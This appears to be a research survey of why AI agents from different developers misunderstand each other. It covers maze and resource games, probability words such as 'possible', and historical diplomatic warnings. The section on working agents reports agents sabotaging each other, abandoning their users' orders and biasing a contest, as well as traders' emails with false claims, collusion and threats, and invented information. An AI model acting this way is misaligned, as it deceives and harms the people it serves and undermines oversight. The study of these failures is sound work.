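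It hardly helped to have agents reason more or to tell customer agents that they were not responsible for the seller's business. Requiring agents to state their role in a separate field before each message worked better, and cut the rate to about 9% in the GPT and Claude Sonnet 4 models tested. The software passed only the message to the other agent, so the benefit came from reminding the sender of its role.

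### Whether the difference between models is to blame

The coordinate error, the falling accuracy with baskets and most of the failures in the resource game also occur between copies of one model, but differences between models could still make them more frequent. In the mazes, Davidson and colleagues found that the odds of a disagreement were 0.60 times as high for same-model pairs as for mixed pairs. If mixed pairs disagreed in half their conversations, same-model pairs would therefore disagree in 37.5% of theirs.

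Disagreement is a poor measure of misreading, however, because agents can misread each other and still agree, as the two copies of Grok 3 did. An open dispute also gives both agents a chance to find the mistake. When same-model pairs disagreed, they were about as likely as mixed pairs to be arguing over strategy or the meaning of terms (odds ratio 0.97).

Scores are a better test when they account for each model's ability. If differences between models were themselves harmful, two different models should score lower together than the average of their scores when each is paired with a copy of itself. The table makes this comparison for four models that Davidson and colleagues tested in every combination.

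| Pair | Average with own copies | First-named model opens | Second-named model opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Grok 3 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Grok 3 mini and GPT-4.1 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

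Among the stronger models, every mixed pair matched or beat the average for models paired with their own copies, when scores were averaged over which model opened the dialogue. The largest gains were in pairs that included Claude Sonnet 4, which scored unusually low with its own copy. Its copies sometimes kept seeking agreement on a move they had already settled, or explored the maze separately, which the grading software counted as failure. All five pairs from different companies that included a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored below the average for own copies, by 0.05 to 0.11. Most of these differences are within the margins of error, but all are in the same direction.

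In the resource game, the mixed pairs beat the average for the same models paired with their own copies in all nine comparisons, covering three pairs and three degrees of conflict. They did so mainly by avoiding rounds ruined when the two models together ordered more than the supply. When goals conflicted most, this happened in 10.6% of rounds between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, compared with 30.0% and 22.7% when each played its own copy. But two of the three mixed pairs found the best joint plan less often than the average for own copies. Yao and colleagues suggest that varied behaviour helps when goals conflict. Two copies may be more likely to insist on the same resource at the same time, so a mixed pair could do better in this game without understanding each other any better.

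Two other studies suggest the opposite. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested six mixed teams of three models, including one made up of three sizes of Google's Gemma. On tasks that required coordination, all six scored below the average of the same models in uniform teams, by a mean of 3.3 percentage points, though most did better on basic tasks. Each mixed team played only 10 to 20 games. In Zeng and colleagues' basket task, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro ended at 50% accuracy whichever of them gave the descriptions, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 got no more than a third of the baskets right in the first round. Each of these pairings was run at most twice.

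Mixing models therefore has no consistent effect across these tasks. The outcome seems to depend more on how able the models are, which one opens the conversation and whether the task rewards similar or different behaviour. *The Collaboration Tax* adds that the conversation features that predict the loss in same-model pairs also predict it in mixed pairs, where they explain about 35% of the variation. A cleaner test would give two copies of one model different definitions of a word, and two different models the same definition. If the copies did worse, the definitions would matter more than the models' origins.

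Two copies of GPT-5 already solved nearly every maze, so a replication with newer models would need a harder task. No dialogue experiment appears to have tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. Chirra and colleagues tested both models, but only through programs written in advance.

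## How people and models read words such as "likely"

Researchers can compare how people and models read probability words by asking them to express a word such as "likely" as a number. This makes these words easier to study than failed conversations between agents, where it is often hard to tell whether a misread word was the cause. Psychologists have done this with people for more than half a century, and by 2024 researchers were doing it with language models.

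### Agreed wording without agreed meaning

In March 1951, the Board of National Estimates, which prepared forecasts for senior American officials, wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "should be considered a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, a Board member, recalls that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff later asked him what odds the Board had in mind. Kent had meant about 65-35 in favour of an attack, but the chairman and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other Board members, and their answers ranged from 20-80 to 80-20. They had worked on the text together and approved it without noticing that they disagreed.

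In a better-known case from February 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff evaluated a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba. In their memorandum, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume X, Cuba*, they gave the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success". By later accounts, the officers meant about 25% or 30%, but President Kennedy understood a higher chance. Friedman's *War and Chance* reports that senior officials repeatedly cited the judgment in the weeks before the invasion.

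However, the memorandum concerned a landing near the town of Trinidad, and the exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs instead. According to the memorandum, ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. In the attached study, "fair chance" applied to only one of three objectives, which was to hold a beachhead long enough to set up a provisional government and encourage uprisings. Officials who remembered only the phrase therefore didn't know the conditions or the intended odds, so its vagueness can explain only part of what went wrong.

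### What people take the words to mean

Surveys find that such disagreement is normal. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research and reports that people use "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The average can mislead, because an older synthesis of 20 studies found that readers split into two groups, one taking the word to mean a probability near zero and the other near 50%. Kent had described a similar split between people who call anything "possible" if it is not impossible and people who use the word to mean that the chance is low.

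"Likely" is only slightly more precise than "real possibility". In a survey that Collins describes in *How likely is "likely"?*, 90% of the answers for "likely" fell between 55% and 90%. For "real possibility", they fell between 20% and 80%, the same range as the Board's. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 Americans to rate 14 expressions in steps of five percentage points. Two randomly chosen respondents gave an expression the same rating only about 18% of the time, but as a group the respondents still put the expressions in a consistent order.

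The event described also affects the interpretation. According to Ulmer and colleagues, people assign a higher probability to "possible" when it refers to deafness than when it refers to insomnia, even if the two conditions are equally common. They assign higher probabilities to the same words when an event is frequent. "Retaliation is possible" may therefore suggest a higher chance than "a delay is possible" from the same sender.

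### Fixed scales

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to solve the problem with a chart. It put "almost certain" at 87% to 99%, "probable" at 63% to 87%, "chances about even" at 40% to 60%, "probably not" at 20% to 40% and "almost certainly not" at 2% to 12%. The chart had no term for chances between 12% and 20%. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned modifiers such as "serious".

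The chart never became official. Some colleagues laughed at it, and others thought it gave language a false precision. Other intelligence specialists already had their own scales. Photo interpreters used "probable" for what Kent called "almost certain", and "possible" for what he called "probable". An analyst who used Kent's chart to read a photo interpreter's report would therefore have taken its judgments as less certain than intended, and would have had little reason to ask what the words meant, because both vocabularies had written definitions. Kesselman (2008) examined the language of American intelligence estimates over 58 years and found no consistent usage. The most common term was "will", which expresses certainty.

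British intelligence adopted a scale on which a "remote chance" is at most 5% and "highly unlikely" means 10% to 20%. Minton compared the scale with 5,174 people's answers to a quiz. The scale defines "realistic possibility" as 40% to just under 50%, but most of them put it at about 60%, and a sizeable minority put it below 30%. The quiz tested ordinary readers, and officials who use the scale every day may do better. A scale depends on both sides knowing it, as do the standard phrases that pilots learn.

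### What numbers models give

Early tests found that models resembled people in some respects. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Chinese model ERNIE-4 with a survey of 123 people. GPT-4's answers differed significantly from people's for 12 of 17 expressions. Its median matched people's for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even", but differed by 15 percentage points for "likely". A 2026 article from the researchers' university, USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, gives the values for "likely" as 80% for chatbots and 65% for people.

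In August 2026, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic published *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, a broader test of 19 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, several versions of GPT-5 up to GPT-5.5, and small open-weight models. They asked each model ten times what probability each of 11 expressions described. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and nearly always gave the expected answers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The models differed most from people, and from each other, on "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people.

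The other differences were smaller. The models gave both "likely" and "unlikely" higher probabilities than people did, by an average of about 5 points per word. People's averages for the two words add up to 85%, and the models' to nearly 96%. For "very likely" and "very unlikely", the same calculation gives less than 2 points. Some small models, notably Qwen 14B and Llama 3 8B, deviated more than these averages show. The human figures come from a synthesis published in 1990, and usage may have changed since then.

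Asking for an explanation usually made each model's answers more consistent, but it increased the differences between models. It also introduced new errors. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes put "impossible" at 50% because it had no further context, and in one trial it put the word at 90%. GPT-oss-20b once put "almost certain" at 1% because it was estimating how often the question's text would appear in ordinary writing.

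### From a number to a word and back

A sender has to turn its estimate into a word, and the receiver has to turn the word back into an estimate. Petridis and colleagues tested whether models could do both consistently. They gave each model a random number from 0 to 100, asked for a matching word or phrase, and then asked in a separate query what number it meant. The table shows the average difference between the original and final numbers for some of the models.

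| Model or rule | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Always answering 50 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

Some error is unavoidable, because a model has fewer phrases than there are numbers. If a model's answers take only *k* different values, its average error cannot be below 25/*k*. GPT-5.5 used 15 values, so its lowest possible average error is about 1.7 points. Four of the 19 models did worse than always answering 50, and the results for one of them, Mistral 7B, were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

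Two models can each have a low error in this test and still misunderstand each other. One could always use "likely" for 90% and the other always for 60%, and both would score perfectly when tested alone.

### Beliefs and the language of the prompt

How a model reads a word such as "likely" also depends on whether the statement fits the model's prior knowledge. Belem and colleagues gave ten models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that…" and asked how probable Maria thought the statement was. For statements about private matters, such as how many pets Maria's boss has, seven of the models agreed with the most common human answers better than a typical person did. The researchers then used general-knowledge statements, half of them false. The six best models rated the speaker's confidence an average of 7 points lower when the statement was false, even though the speaker used the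 same words. For "possible" the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller effect.

This error matters most when the sender knows something that the receiver doesn't. A receiver that doubts a warning should first work out how confident the sender is, and then decide how far to trust the sender. If its doubts already lower its estimate of the sender's confidence, it counts those doubts twice. Two agents that define "possible" identically can therefore read the same message differently if they hold different beliefs about the world. The models in this test date from 2024 or earlier, and Petridis and colleagues left out speakers and statements, so their newer results do not show whether the problem persists.

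The language of the prompt can also change the probability a model assigns to a phrase. In Tang and colleagues' tests, switching from English to Chinese moved the median for "we doubt" by 65 points in GPT-3.5 and 40 points in GPT-4, but moved the median for "highly likely" by only 10 points in both. The shift for "we doubt" may be so large because the usual Chinese verb for "doubt", *huaiyi*, can also mean "suspect", which implies that something is likely.

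### What a word means and how often it proves right

How often a sender is right when it writes "very likely" may matter more to a receiver than what the sender means by the phrase. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models are right when they use such expressions. They had models attach expressions of uncertainty to their answers, and fitted a value to each expression so that the values would predict which answers were correct. They compared these values with a table of human readings for 115 expressions.

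For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, "almost certain" received 0.68, compared with 0.92 for people. "Very likely" received 0.36, compared with 0.85, and "likely" received 0, compared with 0.66. These fitted values measure how reliable the answers were, so they don't support the researchers' conclusion that the model's understanding of the words differs greatly from people's. When Belem and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly what such expressions meant, its average answers were within about 6 points of people's. GPT-4o may interpret "very likely" much as people do and still use it mainly for answers it gets wrong. The value of 0 for "likely" also looks unreliable, since the researchers used only 300 questions from each set to fit the values and acknowledge that values for rare expressions are unstable.

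Values fitted to one model helped predict another model's correct answers, so the models use these words in partly similar ways. The predictions were modestly accurate, scoring 0.60 to 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### A word on the wrong side of a threshold

Suppose the flour supplier's agent is deciding whether to suspend the bakery chain's credit. The supplier would gain $9,000 if the chain accepts the suspension, but lose $11,000 if the chain retaliates by closing its account. The agent should go ahead only if the chance of retaliation is below 45%, the point at which the expected gain (9,000 × 0.55) equals the expected loss (11,000 × 0.45).

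The supplier's agent asks a risk-assessment agent from another developer how likely retaliation is. The risk-assessment agent puts the chance at 51%, which is the average value the models gave for "possible", and replies, "Retaliation is possible." The supplier's agent looks up "possible" in a table of human averages and finds 37%.

| Chance of retaliation | Expected result of suspending credit | Decision |
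|---|---|---|
| 51%, as the sender meant | −$1,200 | Do not suspend |
| 37%, as the receiver read it | +$1,600 | Suspend |

The supplier's agent suspends the chain's credit and expects a profit, although the estimate it asked for implied a loss. If the chain then closes its account, the records will show that the supplier was warned and went ahead anyway, which could look like deliberate provocation.

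The sender could have avoided the error by sending "51%" instead of "possible". A 14-point gap changes the decision only if the threshold falls within it, which would happen in 14% of cases if thresholds were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The average gap is smaller for most other words, but real thresholds may cluster where decisions are difficult. The example also assumes that the sender uses "possible" for the same probability it would infer from the word. The more consistent models roughly do this, but the weakest do not.

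### What these prompts leave out

Petridis and colleagues' prompts contain an uncertainty word but no event, sender or stakes. In real messages, people hedge more when they address a superior or discuss serious consequences, so "possible" may be a polite way of saying "likely". Ulmer and colleagues found that how five commercial models expressed uncertainty also depended heavily on the subject and the conversation. A rival might also choose a weak word deliberately, and a receiver that suspects this is right not to use the dictionary value.

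The number a model gives for a word also doesn't show how the model would act on it. In the block-building task, GPT-5.1 doubted Lisa's instructions but never asked about them. Similarly, an agent may put "possible" at 51% in a survey and then ignore the word when it makes a decision. A conversation could also go better than the survey suggests, because the receiver can ask what the sender meant. Kent discovered the confusion over "serious possibility" only because one reader asked him for the odds.

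## What observation of working agents shows

Researchers have begun to study runs in which agents work on one system for hours or trade for months, where they can compare what the agents wrote with what they did. Surveys and short games cannot show what a misunderstanding leads to over such long periods. The records of these runs contain a lot of evidence about conflict and error, but they seldom show how the receiver interpreted a message.

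### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with three copies of one Claude model. Each copy had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The program was on a machine that all three could change, and none knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

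With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were impeding them on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other. They locked each other out, stopped each other's programs and disguised their own. An agent that replaced another's work at the start was only following its orders and wasn't signaling anything, but the others mistook this side effect for hostility. The first accusation of sabotage was therefore wrong, but later ones were often correct because the agents had begun to retaliate.

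Mythos 5 agents ended 98% of their runs in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent shutting the others out by force or never reached a settlement. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Some truces in the Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 runs came only after one agent had won by force and then reversed what it had done.

In many of the truces, the agents left notes alongside the shared code. They explained the conflict, apologised, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to step in. They had come to see the interference as the result of conflicting orders. The notes corrected the misreading, but their three users still wanted three different languages. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up their users' instructions. In one run, the agent working in Rust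 looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust.

Like the two copies of Grok 3 in the maze, these agents misread each other even though they were copies of one model. No agent knew that the others had orders of their own. Anthropic reports no runs in which the agents knew each other's orders from the start, so it is unclear how much of the sabotage came from not knowing them. Agents with incompatible orders might have fought anyway. Anthropic also tested no mixed groups, so the results do not show whether agents from different developers would escalate faster.

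### What counts of failures include

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines records from seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents. Its classification, MAST, has 14 types of failure in three groups: poor specification of the system, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. In the current version of the paper, which covers 1,642 records, misalignment between agents accounts for about 32% of failures. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes a higher figure, 36.94%, from an earlier version with just over 200 records.

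Neither figure measures how often agents misread each other. The most common type in the group, at 13.2% of all failures, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions, which can happen without any misunderstanding between agents. Withholding information accounts for 0.85%. The type closest to the flour supplier's error, at 6.8%, is acting on a wrong assumption instead of asking, and some of those assumptions may have been about the task rather than a message. The agents in each team also shared a framework, and their models are now old.

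Teams of different models may find communication harder than teams of copies of one model. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, mixed teams had more communication failures but fewer failures to correct a mistake. The researchers suggest that copies coordinate easily but tend to miss the same mistakes. This comparison covers only debates that ended in a wrong answer. Of 500 debates that ended in the right answer, 91.2% contained some error. A wrong framing of the question that persisted through the discussion was much more damaging, appearing in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones.

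The agents in these studies all worked for the same owner. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs in which each agent served a different person or organisation and kept its own documents. The models included Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Many failures occurred because agents were wrong about what the other side had. Some agents asked a partner to analyse files that only the sender had. One partner replied that it did not have the contract and that the files were probably on the sender's machine. Other partners answered using assumptions drawn from their own instructions, and did not mention that the files were missing.

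No agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. For example, one agent said it could not reach the web because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages with a script. The rest of the team accepted false claims like this and stopped trying. They understood the messages correctly, so better definitions would not have helped. Comparing records helped with another problem, in which two parties filed different versions of the same agreement. Agents that avoided this problem restated the terms before filing, as one put it, "so our two copies reconcile line by line".

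Shekkizhar and colleagues relied heavily on automated labelling and made no claim about how common each failure is. Their results are mainly useful as a list of failures that occur between agents with separate owners.

### Emails between competing traders

The largest set of messages between agents from several developers comes from a simulated market. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 emails from 20 runs, each simulating a year. Usually four agents ran rival vending-machine businesses at one location, starting with $500 each. They could see each other's prices, trade goods and email each other. The agents used 13 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

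The researchers classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned because they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. False claims made up about 65% of these. Two other judge models put the overall share at 11.5% and 10.4%. All three judges probably missed some cases, since the main judge found only 57% of the misaligned emails in a small set that a researcher labelled by hand.

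An email counts as misaligned because of what it does, regardless of what the recipient understands. In one misaligned email, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed to Gemini 3 Pro that they align their prices, with water at $3.00. The proposal is clear, and the email counts whether or not Gemini agreed. If a seller had honestly offered 40 units and the buyer had expected 40 cases, the email would have counted as neutral, however much the confusion cost them. The rate of misunderstanding could therefore be higher or lower than 12.6%.

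A false claim does not prove that the sender lied. The emails contained 137 false claims about payments, all of which the sender could have checked in its bank records. In 73% of these cases, the sender had looked at the records within the previous simulated day. It may have misread, forgotten or ignored them. The researchers had the sender's reasoning for 218 misaligned emails, and this reasoning confirmed the intent in only 33 of them. They saw only summaries of the reasoning, so the true number may be higher.

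Li and colleagues found that the odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high if any of the last five emails from a trading partner was misaligned. For an agent that would otherwise misbehave in 12% of its replies, this means about 18%. Misreading could be involved, since some agents may have taken a partner's honest mistake for a lie and lied in return. Others may have recognised a real lie. The study searched the reasoning behind each email for deceptive intent, but did not examine how the writer had interpreted the previous email. It might be possible to find this in the same logs, at least for emails that received a reply.

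Whether agents came from the same developer made no clear difference to how they behaved towards each other. With the main judge's labels, the odds of a misaligned email were 1.12 times as high between agents from the same developer as between agents from different developers, a difference well within the margin of error. With labels from a GPT model, the ratio was 1.71. If anything, agents behaved worse towards others from their own developer, but this result also doesn't measure how well they understood each other.

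### Agents of different companies in real use

There appears to be no documented case in which deployed agents from different companies came into serious conflict because one misunderstood the other. Anthropic writes that behaviour seen in real use inspired its experiment with conflicting orders, but it does not describe the original case. Agents have also entered other organisations' systems without permission, as Shekkizhar and colleagues note, but this is a different problem from misreading a message.

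The closest thing to a public record is the AI Village, an ongoing project in which agents share a group chat and use the internet to pursue goals such as running online shops. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Kozobarich later reported in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the project had grown to 27 agents working eight hours a day.

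AI Village's known troubles are minor. The organisers removed OpenAI's o3 after it had spread invented information for months, which misled the other agents even though they understood its messages correctly. AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* mentions a dispute in which GPT-5.1 corrected Gemini 3.1 Pro about replying to humans, and Gemini insisted that its own prompt allowed it. Both may have been right if their instructions differed. In a more serious case, Gemini 2.5 Pro misread its surroundings rather than a message, and came to believe that an adversary was working against it through the system. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that the organisers asked the other agents to help over chat, and they resolved the matter in nine minutes.

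These agents shared a chat, had human organisers and had little to lose, so their quick recovery is weak evidence of how well rival firms' agents would recover. The lack of known conflicts between companies' agents is also weak evidence that such conflicts are rare, because companies rarely publish their agents' messages and a misreading could easily pass for a late delivery or an ordinary billing dispute.

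### What a log would have to record

To identify a misreading, an investigator must know what the sender meant and what the receiver understood, and rule out noise, lying and disbelief. The table shows what this would require in the flour case.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The message as sent and as delivered | "40 units" arrived unchanged |
| The sender's instructions and records at the time | A unit was a 25-kilogram sack, and the chain meant to cover one gap |
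| The receiver's interpretation, written before it acted | The supplier's agent understood 40 tonnes and a threat to leave |
| What each agent did, and the real state of stocks and accounts | The chain was telling the truth, and the supplier suspended its credit |
| Later corrections and their cost | When anyone noticed, and what the missing flour cost |

Comparing the sent and delivered messages matters because damage can be hard to notice. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately delayed, dropped or altered messages between agents. Among failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. When part of a message's content was missing, the share was 76.2%. An investigator who saw only the delivered text could easily blame the receiver for misreading it.

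Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that without a record of the real state of affairs, an outsider cannot tell whether an agent that reports a document as "not provided" is mistaken or lying. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which analyses 20,574 sessions between programmers and coding agents, offers a model for the last row. Its records cover what the programmer wanted, what the agent did instead, how the programmer corrected it and the consequences of the error. Programmers often say when an agent has misunderstood them, but a purchasing agent that takes "Noted" for acceptance sees nothing to correct.

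The receiver's interpretation is the hardest item to obtain. Summaries of a model's reasoning are incomplete, and an agent that has to explain itself afterwards may invent a reason. It would be better to have the agent fill in a short form before it acts, giving the quantity, the unit and whether it reads the message as a request, a warning or a threat. An investigator who also has the same version of the model, with its instructions and memory, can resend the message many times, replacing "40 units" with "40 sacks of 25 kilograms" half the time, and see whether the agent still suspends the credit.

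Two firms would have to combine their records to do any of this. Each firm's log of the flour order would look consistent on its own, and neither firm would have much reason to show the other its agent's instructions, especially during a dispute.

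## Diplomatic warnings misread before wars

Governments on both sides of some wars, unlike the two firms in the flour case, have released their telegrams, minutes and intelligence reports. Historians can therefore compare what a sender meant by a warning with what the receiving officials wrote about it at the time.

A warning can fail because it never reaches the decision-makers, because they misunderstand it, because they don't believe the sender will act on it, or because they believe it and go ahead anyway. Only misunderstanding is a semantic mismatch. The best evidence of whether they understood a warning is often their own paraphrase of it. An official who restates a warning correctly and then calls it a bluff has understood it. Diplomats also use the word "warning" loosely to include threats, such as China's message to the United States in 1950.

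| Case | Received | Understood | Believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey to Lichnowsky, 29 July 1914 | Yes | Yes | Yes, and overridden |
| Zhou Enlai through Panikkar, October 1950 | Yes | Largely | Only by a minority |
| Planned withdrawal of HMS *Endurance*, 1981–82 | No message sent | Argentina inferred one | Does not apply |
| Glaspie to Saddam Hussein, 25 July 1990 | Yes, but with no threat of force | Disputed | Disputed |

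### Grey's words to the German ambassador, July 1914

Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914 with German backing. If Russia came to Serbia's aid, Germany planned to attack France through Belgium, so its leaders hoped Britain would stay neutral. On 29 July the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the German ambassador, Prince Lichnowsky, that Britain had no thought of interfering in the dispute as it stood. He added that if Germany and then France became involved, the issue might affect all European interests. Grey did not want Lichnowsky "misled by the friendly tone of our conversation" into expecting Britain to stand aside. In *The genesis of the great war in the light of official documents*, a wartime defence of German policy, Helfferich quotes Grey's report and concedes that the statement could not have been plainer.

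Mombauer (2016), in *Sir Edward Grey, Germany, and the Origins of the First World War*, looks at the crisis from the German side and finds that German leaders took this warning at face value. Kaiser Wilhelm II covered Lichnowsky's telegram with angry notes. He and his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, even thought British policy was firmer than it was. The British Cabinet had met that day and put off a decision, and only Grey and Winston Churchill favoured going to war. Grey had meanwhile told France and Russia that Britain was under no obligation to intervene. The Germans understood what he said to Lichnowsky but did not know that he lacked the authority to commit his government.

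German leaders had not believed the earlier warnings from their ambassador in London, Lichnowsky. On 9 July 1914, Grey had told him that Britain would in no case side with the aggressor in a continental war. The German foreign ministry distrusted Lichnowsky, who wanted peace at all costs. Bethmann had complained two days earlier that the English were duping the ambassador, and in February the foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, had urged Lichnowsky to be more optimistic about the English. The historian Thomas Otte, whom Mombauer quotes, says the problem was that "Berlin did not listen to its own ambassador".

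Other historians put more of the blame on Grey. Luigi Albertini thought Grey never spoke plainly enough to Lichnowsky, and Sean McMeekin accuses him of sending misleading positive signals. Jörn Leonhard argues that Grey's readiness to mediate encouraged the Germans to hope for British neutrality even while his ministry was clearly signaling otherwise. But Grey probably could not have been much blunter earlier, because the Cabinet would not have supported him.

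In the early hours of 30 July, after reading Lichnowsky's telegram, Bethmann urged Austria-Hungary to accept mediation. Mombauer's conclusion that nothing Grey said made the slightest difference to German resolve is therefore a little too strong. But the pressure did not last, and Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August.

The clearest misunderstanding of meaning came that same day, when Lichnowsky reported what looked like an offer of British, and possibly French, neutrality. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who had built the German fleet partly to frighten Britain into friendlier relations, took the report as proof that his policy was working. The British corrected the mistake within hours. This misunderstanding is a poor example of a misreading that causes war, because it briefly made a wider war look less likely.

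### Zhou Enlai's message to Washington, October 1950

In September 1950, American-led United Nations forces were driving the North Korean army out of South Korea. On 27 September, President Harry Truman authorised them to pursue it across the 38th parallel, the line that had divided the two countries. The United States had no diplomatic relations with Communist China and no direct way to contact its leaders, so shortly after midnight on 3 October, Premier Zhou Enlai gave a message to the Indian ambassador in Beijing, K. M. Panikkar.

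In the Chinese record, the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), Zhou says that if American troops crossed the parallel, China could not sit by and ignore it, using the words *women yao guan*. The verb *guan* can mean to take charge of something, deal with it or concern oneself with it, and Zhou did not mention sending troops. Panikkar twice asked him what he meant by "localising" the conflict, but the record contains no question about *guan*.

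The message was more explicit by the time it reached American embassies. *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (Webb, 1950), a telegram of 5 October, reports that China would send troops across the frontier to defend North Korea if American forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. The published Chinese record does not include that exception, although Zhou referred specifically to American troops. He may have said more than the record contains, or Panikkar may have made the meaning explicit when he passed the message on. Either way, the Americans received an explicit version, so a vague verb cannot explain why they went ahead.

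Delay cannot explain the misreading either. Panikkar told Zhou that the Americans might cross within 12 hours, but that his government would need 18 hours to receive his telegram and act. Zhou replied that this was the Americans' affair. But the Americans received the warning on 3 October, several days before their main forces crossed.

American officials understood Zhou's threat to intervene in Korea. Ovodenko's *(Mis)interpreting Threats* (2007), a study of American records, shows that they disagreed about whether to believe it. The ambassador in Moscow, Alan Kirk, called it a "ploy". U. Alexis Johnson, who worked on north-east Asia at the State Department, thought it was probably a bluff but recommended sending only South Korean troops north to avoid the risk. The department's China office wrote that the threat "cannot safely be regarded as a bluff". On 12 October, the CIA still saw no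 convincing sign that China intended full-scale intervention.

The messenger made the warning easier to dismiss. The CIA considered India politically biased against American actions in Korea, and the Indian History Collective's *Panikkar's 1950 Ordeal* recalls the nickname "Panicky Panikkar". But Ovodenko attributes the disbelief mainly to three assumptions. Many officials thought the Soviet Union controlled Chinese policy, so when the Soviets stayed out of the war, these officials expected China to stay out too. They also assumed Chinese leaders weighed the military odds as American officials did. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said Chinese intervention would be "sheer madness", and others thought China had missed its best opportunity to intervene in the summer. Finally, they believed American assurances of peaceful intentions had reassured Beijing.

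The last assumption was wrong about how China understood American signals. The State Department had contrary information before Zhou spoke. *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Kirk) to the Secretary of State* (1950), a telegram of 29 September, relayed a report that Chinese leaders were convinced the Americans would carry the war into China and restore Chiang Kai-shek, the defeated Nationalist leader. In June, Truman had sent a fleet to the Taiwan Strait, which he saw as keeping the peace between Chiang and the mainland. American aircraft had also struck places in Manchuria, apparently by accident. Officials in Washington considered these actions compatible with peaceful aims, but Chinese leaders saw a growing threat.

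The Joint Chiefs of Staff did allow for the possibility of Chinese intervention. On 9 October, they told General Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander, to continue even if the Chinese intervened, provided he had a reasonable chance of success. The next day, China publicly declared that its people could not "stand idly by". *The Consul General at Hong Kong (Wilkinson) to the Secretary of State* (1950) reported that this had not changed the general opinion there that China would stay out. On 15 October, MacArthur told Truman that any Chinese troops who intervened would be slaughtered. According to Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand*, about 80,000 crossed into Korea between 14 October and 1 November.

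Historians disagree about whether stopping at the parallel would have kept China out. Allen Whiting, in an early study, treated the warnings as a genuine attempt to deter an advance that China feared. Chen Jian gives more weight to Mao Zedong's ambition to spread revolution, and Shen Zhihua gives more to Mao's wish for Soviet security guarantees and economic aid. If either is right, heeding the warning might not have kept China out. Chinese leaders were still arguing about intervention when Zhou spoke, and Mao settled the matter only on 13 October. An American who judged on 3 October that China had not firmly decided to fight would have been correct, but that did not mean the threat was a bluff.

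### Why officials look past words

The political scientist Robert Jervis offered an explanation for such disbelief in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). He defined a signal as a statement or action whose meaning depends on an understanding between sender and receiver. A liar can send a signal as easily as an honest person can, so it does not by itself prove that it is true. An index is evidence the receiver trusts because it is hard to fake and seems tied to what the sender can or will do. Zhou's message was a signal, while Chinese divisions fighting in Korea would have been an index.

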